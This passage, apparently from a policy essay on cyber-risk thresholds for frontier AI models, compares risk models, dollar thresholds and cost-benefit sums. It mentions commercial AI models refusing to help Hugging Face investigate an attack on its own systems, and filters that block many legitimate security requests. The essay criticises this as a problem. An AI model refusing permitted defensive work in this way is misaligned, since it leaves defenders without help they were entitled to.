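| Anterola and colleagues | World total of $500 billion; success rate on the cyber range | Division into ten routes; extra attempts; release multipliers |
| *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* | Past attack rates and losses, where available; AI test scores | Gaps in the baseline; effect of each test score on each step |
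| *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* | Click rates, phishing counts and test results, as proposed inputs | Which variables to link; most of the probabilities |

All three models rely on judgement to estimate how much AI changes what attackers do. Better incident data would improve the starting values but would not settle that estimate. Disagreements are easiest to find in SaferAI's model, because experts can challenge one step at a time. Only Anterola and colleagues' model shows how a choice about release changes a dollar total, but that total is the least trustworthy output.

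### Why almost any uplift exceeds $1 billion

With a base of $500 billion, a 1% rise adds $5 billion. Lukosiute and colleagues calculate that a 0.2% rise adds $1 billion, a 2% rise adds $10 billion and a 20% rise adds $100 billion. Even if the true base is only $100 billion, a 1% rise adds $1 billion.

Many things could cause a rise that small. GovAI's estimate assumes that losses grow with the economy, so 3% growth in world output would add $15 billion without any change in attackers' abilities. Translation software probably increases losses from phishing by more than 0.2%, but few people would call it a catastrophic risk.

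The range test makes little difference to the result. For a model that never completed the simulated attack, Anterola and colleagues estimate $49.9 billion a year in added harm, nearly all of it from phishing, fraud and other low-skill crime. Mythos Preview completed the attack in six of ten attempts, which raises the estimate to $67.9 billion. Both figures are far above $1 billion a year, so a limit set at that level cannot distinguish a model that can break into a company by itself from one that writes convincing phishing emails.

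Their model also ignores the help that AI gives defenders, which is probably greatest against this kind of crime. But even if defenders cancelled all the added harm from low-skill attacks, about $18 billion would remain. Anterola and colleagues seem to recognise that they cannot rely much on the dollar figures. They propose stronger safeguards for any model that reliably completes the range, and justify this by the change in ability rather than the estimated harm.

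Nobody could confirm a 1% rise afterwards either, because the interval around the total is $900 billion wide. Lukosiute and colleagues suggest watching for more direct signs, such as AI-written code in malware, criminals' discussions of AI tools, and changes in who fraud operations hire.

### Why a yearly total is not a single incident

California's $1 billion threshold applies to a single incident. For phishing, Anterola and colleagues model AI as adding about 1.9 million successful account thefts a year at $10,000 each, or $19 billion in total, but each theft is far below the threshold. They acknowledge this mismatch and use $1 billion a year only as a rough reference point.

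A comparison with the law needs a different sum:

*added catastrophes per year = sum over all routes of (added successes per year × chance that one success costs more than $1 billion)*

The model gives an average loss for each route but no spread around it, so it cannot supply the second term. Its figures still suggest how much the answer would differ from the change in total losses, which public release raises by $68 billion a year. Two routes, disruption of critical infrastructure and national-scale compromise, have average losses above $1 billion. Public release adds about 0.0026 successful attacks a year through these two routes combined, or one every 380 years. It also adds about one successful attack through a software supplier every three years, with an average loss of $500 million. If one in ten of those supplier attacks caused losses above $1 billion, AI would add one such catastrophe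 about every 29 years.

The model's baseline is also a poor guide to large attacks. It implies that, before AI, the world suffered six infrastructure attacks a year averaging $3 billion each, and more than one national-scale compromise a year averaging $10 billion. Since 2009, recorded attacks costing $1 billion or more have happened about once every two years, and only NotPetya came near $10 billion. Espionage losses that nobody has priced might explain part of the gap, but a simpler explanation is that Anterola and colleagues chose the ten routes' values to add up to $500 billion.

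It can also be unclear what counts as one incident. If a gang uses one software flaw to take $100,000 from each of 10,000 companies, the total loss is $1 billion, and a court might count this as one incident or as 10,000.

A yearly total can also hide the risk of a catastrophe, because an extra 1% yearly chance of a $100 billion attack adds as much to it as a 0.2% rise in everyday crime. Ziosi and colleagues note that risk-management standards call for comparable scales but do not require a single number. A developer could therefore publish two estimates for each model: the added harm per year from all attacks, and the added yearly chance of a single attack above a stated size.

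## Choosing the level of harm a threshold should guard against

A developer that has estimated both the added harm per year and the added chance of a catastrophe still has to decide how much harm justifies costly safeguards. It could base its capability threshold on the risk of a single attack costing $100 billion, $10 billion or $1 billion, or on the total harm from all attacks in a year. The choice affects which abilities it tests for and how many of its models need safeguards.

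### A single $100 billion attack

The argument for choosing the highest level of harm rests on the frameworks' purpose, which *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (Frontier Model Forum, 2026) describes as managing severe or extreme risks. A $100 billion attack fits that purpose much better than a $1 billion one and is more likely to cause irreversible harm.

Very large attacks may also account for most of the expected loss, even though they are rare. Suppose that no attack can cost more than $1 trillion. With a tail index of 1, only a tenth of the attacks costing at least $10 billion would cost $100 billion or more, but they would cause 59% of the expected loss from the whole group. Their share would be 79% with an index of 0.7 and 27% with an index of 1.5.

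The strongest objection to a $100 billion threshold is that it would trigger too late. In its study of the US power grid, GovAI concludes that before a model could help low-skilled attackers cause $100 billion in damage, it would probably create worse dangers elsewhere. A developer that worries mainly about $100 billion attacks can also set its threshold lower. WannaCry could have done far more damage without its kill switch, and no capability test can distinguish between those two outcomes. A threshold based on $10 billion worms would therefore guard against $100 billion worms too, although more models would cross it.

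### A single $10 billion attack

GovAI thinks that grid attacks causing $10 billion in damage would be much easier to carry out and may make a more useful trigger. At GovAI's cost per person-hour, a blackout would cause that much damage if it affected 10 million people for a week or 100 million people for about 17 hours. Attackers would need to hit far fewer targets to cause the smaller blackout, and they would not have to keep engineers from restoring power for days to cause the shorter one.

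This mark also has a precedent in NotPetya, and Halstead and Righetti's worm model gives developers a specific ability to test for.

However, NotPetya is only one event and may have cost less than $10 billion. No grid attack has come close to that amount. A $10 billion blackout would be roughly 500 to 7,500 times as disruptive as the 2015 blackout in Ukraine. If attacks on this scale are easier, the most capable states may also need little help from AI to carry them out, so AI would mainly increase the danger from other attackers.

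Even so, $10 billion seems the best of the four choices for safeguards that delay or restrict a release. A $10 billion threshold is less likely to trigger too late than a $100 billion one, and a $10 billion attack would still be about as bad as the worst on record.

### A single $1 billion attack

A $1 billion threshold would match the laws in California and New York, and it is the only single-event threshold with enough past attacks to estimate a base rate. Eight such attacks have occurred since 2009, or about one every two years. People could also notice a change in this rate fairly quickly. If AI tripled it, we would expect about four attacks in three years, while at the old rate there would be only about a 5.5% chance of four or more.

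However, societies have repeatedly absorbed losses of this size, and a developer that restricted every model able to contribute to such a loss might have to restrict almost any model that is good at programming. The law does not require these restrictions. As Anterola and colleagues point out, California can penalise a developer for failing to follow its own framework, but not for missing a capability threshold shared by all companies.

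Whether an attack reaches the $1 billion mark also depends heavily on which costs are counted. Surnow puts Equifax's short-term costs at $221.5 million and its legal settlements at $575 million to $700 million, which adds up to less than $1 billion. A court also ordered the company to spend $1 billion or more on better security. The breach counts as a catastrophe only if that spending is included as damage, which brings the total to at least $1.8 billion.

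### The total harm in a year

A threshold that covers only very large single attacks leaves out most of the damage, because attacks costing $1 billion or more make up under 0.4% of the estimated yearly cost of cybercrime. The Frontier Model Forum leaves open how frameworks should treat AI that helps many novices, as opposed to AI that helps one attacker cause enormous harm. GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* suggests that the EU's Code of Practice could cover both.

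The main reply is that nobody can measure the total well enough to enforce a limit on it. Even the direction of the change is uncertain, because AI also helps defenders. Anterola and colleagues calculate that if defences cancelled half of the added harm from low-skill attacks, their estimate for public release would fall from $67.9 billion a year to $43.1 billion, and if defences cancelled three-quarters, it would fall to $30.7 billion.

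A threshold of $1 billion in total yearly harm would also cover almost every capable model. Yearly totals are more useful for justifying protections that developers can apply to all their models, such as detecting accounts that run scams, than for deciding which models to hold back.

### Whether a fixed threshold is the wrong tool

Defenders can use the same abilities as attackers, for example to find flaws in their own software and fix them. This is an argument against any fixed threshold. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* described a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI can give defenders an advantage before strong hacking abilities become widely available. Restricting a model during that period could waste the advantage. A fixed threshold may also become outdated, because an ability that seems advanced now may soon be a routine part of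 defence.

Whether defenders gain more depends on several factors. For worms, Halstead and Righetti's list includes how quickly each side finds flaws, whether both sides find the same ones, and how long users take to install fixes. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, attackers find 10 of them, and defenders find and fix 50. Attackers will have about five usable flaws left if both sides search at random, but none if both find the easiest flaws first.

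The best reply to this objection is that a threshold can determine who gets access first without denying access to everyone. Controlling the timing matters because defenders have an advantage only until attackers get similar models. *Tipping the Scales* (2025) argues that choices about how to develop and deploy AI can shift the balance between attack and defence. OpenAI sells models to defenders and so benefits from the case for wide access, but it still applies its own thresholds. The objection is strong against a threshold that blocks defenders, but much weaker against one that gives them access before attackers.

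### What a reviewer should ask

A reviewer should first ask whether the developer has described how the capability could lead to the harm. The Frontier Model Forum recommends scenarios that specify the attacker, the flaw, the techniques, the stages of the attack and its estimated impact, and suggests linking these scenarios to capability tests. Some thresholds include some of these details. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* quotes one from the AI company Magic, in which a malicious person with a talented computer science undergraduate's skills spends three months and $1 million on computing and has "a substantial chance of breaking critical infrastructure". This threshold specifies the attacker, the time and the budget, but not the amount of damage.

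It also gives no probability, since "substantial" could mean 10% or 60%. The Forum acknowledges a similar problem with "significant" uplift, which developers have to interpret for themselves. A usable limit might be that releasing a model must not raise the yearly chance of a $10 billion attack from 6% to more than 7%. Koessler and colleagues note that risk thresholds can help prevent motivated reasoning about how much risk is acceptable, which is a good reason to set the number before seeing the test results.

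OpenAI's Critical level seems too high for a model to cross it before new attackers could cause another NotPetya. A destructive worm may need only one excellent exploit for widely used software, whereas the first Critical test requires exploits for many hardened systems. The break-in at Hugging Face came before OpenAI first said that one of its models might be Critical. A model would probably reach OpenAI's High level earlier.

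Companies also differ in whether they have a threshold for cyber capabilities. In April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the simulated attack on a corporate network in two of ten tries, and OpenAI rated the model High and added safeguards. Anthropic's Mythos Preview did better but crossed no threshold, because Anthropic had none for cyber. Anthropic still restricted access to the model. Anterola and colleagues propose requiring stronger safeguards from any company once a model's success rate on this test is distinguishable from zero.

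Anterola and colleagues want the lower end of the confidence interval for a model's success rate to be above zero, so that one lucky run cannot trigger the threshold. Their rule does not prevent this, because with the interval they specify, a single success in ten tries gives a lower end of about 0.25%. Ten tries can also miss a dangerous model, since one with a true success rate of 10% would fail every time in about 35% of such tests. More tries would help, as would a minimum rate above zero. The rule also needs a fixed computing budget, as they recognise.

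Finally, a reviewer should ask how much false alarms hinder defenders. If one in 1,000 requests for hacking help were malicious, a filter that blocked 90% of malicious requests and 2% of legitimate ones would block about 22 legitimate requests for every malicious one. Hugging Face had this problem when commercial models refused to help it investigate the attack on its own systems. A developer should publish how often its safeguards block security professionals, how long those professionals wait for an exemption, and how many attacks the safeguards probably stop.

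### Over what period to count harm

Halstead and Righetti argue that developers should count the expected harm from misuse over only about 6 to 12 months when they set capability thresholds. Their first reason is that attackers will soon have an alternative. Models that anyone can download were about six months behind the leading ones, according to an early 2025 estimate. Users can easily remove the safeguards from these downloadable models. Once one of them is equally capable, protecting the developer's own model prevents much less harm.

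Their second reason concerns regulation. Governments often apply rules to models trained with more than a set amount of computation, but better algorithms make each unit of computation two to six times as effective every year. The amount of computation a dollar buys also grows by a factor of 1.6 to 2.9 a year. Together, these could cut the cost of matching a given model by a factor of 3 to 17 in a year. A developer below the legal limit could therefore catch up with today's leading models in less than a year. Governments might also relax the limit. Developers can also improve models by using more computation when the models run, which limits on training do not cover.

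Evidence from outside GovAI broadly supports the upper end of this period. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), reports that, according to most assessments, China will match the leading models' cyber abilities in slightly less than a year, if it has not already. But a model held by one government is not available to every criminal, so safeguards could remain useful against other attackers for longer.

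A short period makes sense only if the developer counts all the harm from attacks that begin within it. If hackers use a model to break into power companies this year but wait five years to cut the power, that damage should count, even though other models would have caught up long before. Another problem is that if every company assumes a competitor will soon release an equally dangerous model, each has a reason to weaken its own safeguards, which may make the assumption come true. Reviewers should therefore ask for evidence of how far behind other models are, and check it again before each major release.

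### A worked decision

Koessler and colleagues identify three judgements behind any risk threshold: how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of safeguards should matter, and how to deal with uncertainty. To see how these interact, suppose that releasing an AI model with ordinary protections would add the following attacks over the next year. The added frequencies are a third to a half of recent rates.

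| Cost of one attack | Added attacks per year | Assumed average cost | Added harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion to $10 billion | 0.2 | $3 billion | $0.6 billion |
| $10 billion to $100 billion | 0.02 | $30 billion | $0.6 billion |
| $100 billion or more | 0.002 | $300 billion | $0.6 billion |

Suppose that stronger safeguards would prevent 60% of the added attacks of every size. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring has a computing overhead of about 20%. If running the hypothetical model costs $1 billion a year, similar monitoring would cost $0.2 billion. Blocking and delaying legitimate users' work might cost another $0.1 billion, for a total of $0.3 billion a year.

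A developer that counts attacks of $10 billion or more would then calculate

*($0.6 billion + $0.6 billion) × 60% = $0.72 billion of harm prevented*

and add the safeguards. Counting only attacks of $100 billion or more would give $0.36 billion, which still justifies them, but narrowly. Including attacks from $1 billion would give $1.08 billion. The next table uses the $10 billion mark and changes one assumption at a time.

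| Change | Harm prevented | Cost of safeguards | Add them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0.72 billion | $0.3 billion | Yes |
| Safeguards prevent 30% of added attacks | $0.36 billion | $0.3 billion | Yes, narrowly |
| AI adds no attacks of $100 billion or more | $0.36 billion | $0.3 billion | Yes, narrowly |
| Six months of harm, same cost | $0.36 billion | $0.3 billion | Yes, narrowly |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | $0.72 billion | $0.5 billion | Yes |
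| AI adds a quarter as many attacks | $0.18 billion | $0.3 billion | No |
| Safeguards keep defenders from preventing 15% of existing attacks | $0.72 billion | $0.8 billion | No |

The decision reverses in the last row because existing attacks already cost so much. With a tail index of 1 and a $1 trillion ceiling, attacks costing $10 billion or more are expected to cost about $3.3 billion a year in total. If defenders with full access to the model could prevent 15% of that, taking away their access would cost about $0.5 billion a year. The decision reverses when the share they could prevent reaches about 13%. A developer could avoid much of this cost by giving vetted defenders full access, so the result supports designing better safeguards more than it supports having none.

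The number of added attacks is the other assumption that matters most. The decision changes if the true number is less than about 42% of the assumed number, and the estimates from Halstead and Righetti's worm model are uncertain by much more than that. Combining two changes that each come close to reversing the decision, such as weaker safeguards and a shorter period, would also reverse it.

The table counts each dollar of loss equally, whether it comes from a small attack or a huge one, so anyone who gives extra weight to huge losses would favour the safeguards more strongly. It also adds the developer's monitoring costs to the harm from attacks, which falls mostly on the public, so a company that considered only its own finances might choose differently. This is one reason to agree with Koessler and colleagues that regulators are the most legitimate people to set the limit.

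### Common errors

The first error is to assume that something carries no risk because it has never happened. No cyberattack has cost $100 billion, but the record since 1998 is compatible with one every nine years. People can make the same mistake with capability tests. Anterola and colleagues list Claude Opus 4.6's success rate on the simulated corporate attack as below 5% because it failed all ten tries, but ten failures alone are compatible with a true rate as high as about 26%.

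It is also a mistake to treat a scenario as a forecast. Insurance Journal's *Business Blackout* gives a trillion-dollar figure for the Lloyd's scenario, which is an estimate of what might follow if the attack happened. Multiplying that figure by an invented probability would not make it a prediction. CSIS's *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack* describes power, banking, flights and phones all failing in 2030, and calls this "unnervingly plausible". Adding failures to a scenario makes it more vivid, but it also makes that exact combination less likely.

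Yearly totals are also easy to confuse with single events. GovAI writes that a 20% rise in cybercrime would cross commonly cited damage thresholds by adding $100 billion a year. That is true only of thresholds that count yearly totals, and GovAI also observes that companies' frameworks typically focus on single events.

Finally, AI does not cause all the harm from an attack in which someone used it. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* describes a criminal with limited technical skills who used an AI coding agent to extort 17 organisations in a month, with demands of up to $500,000. If the criminal could have extorted five of them without AI, then AI added 12 victims. If another freely available model would have worked just as well, AI still added those 12, but the particular model used added none.
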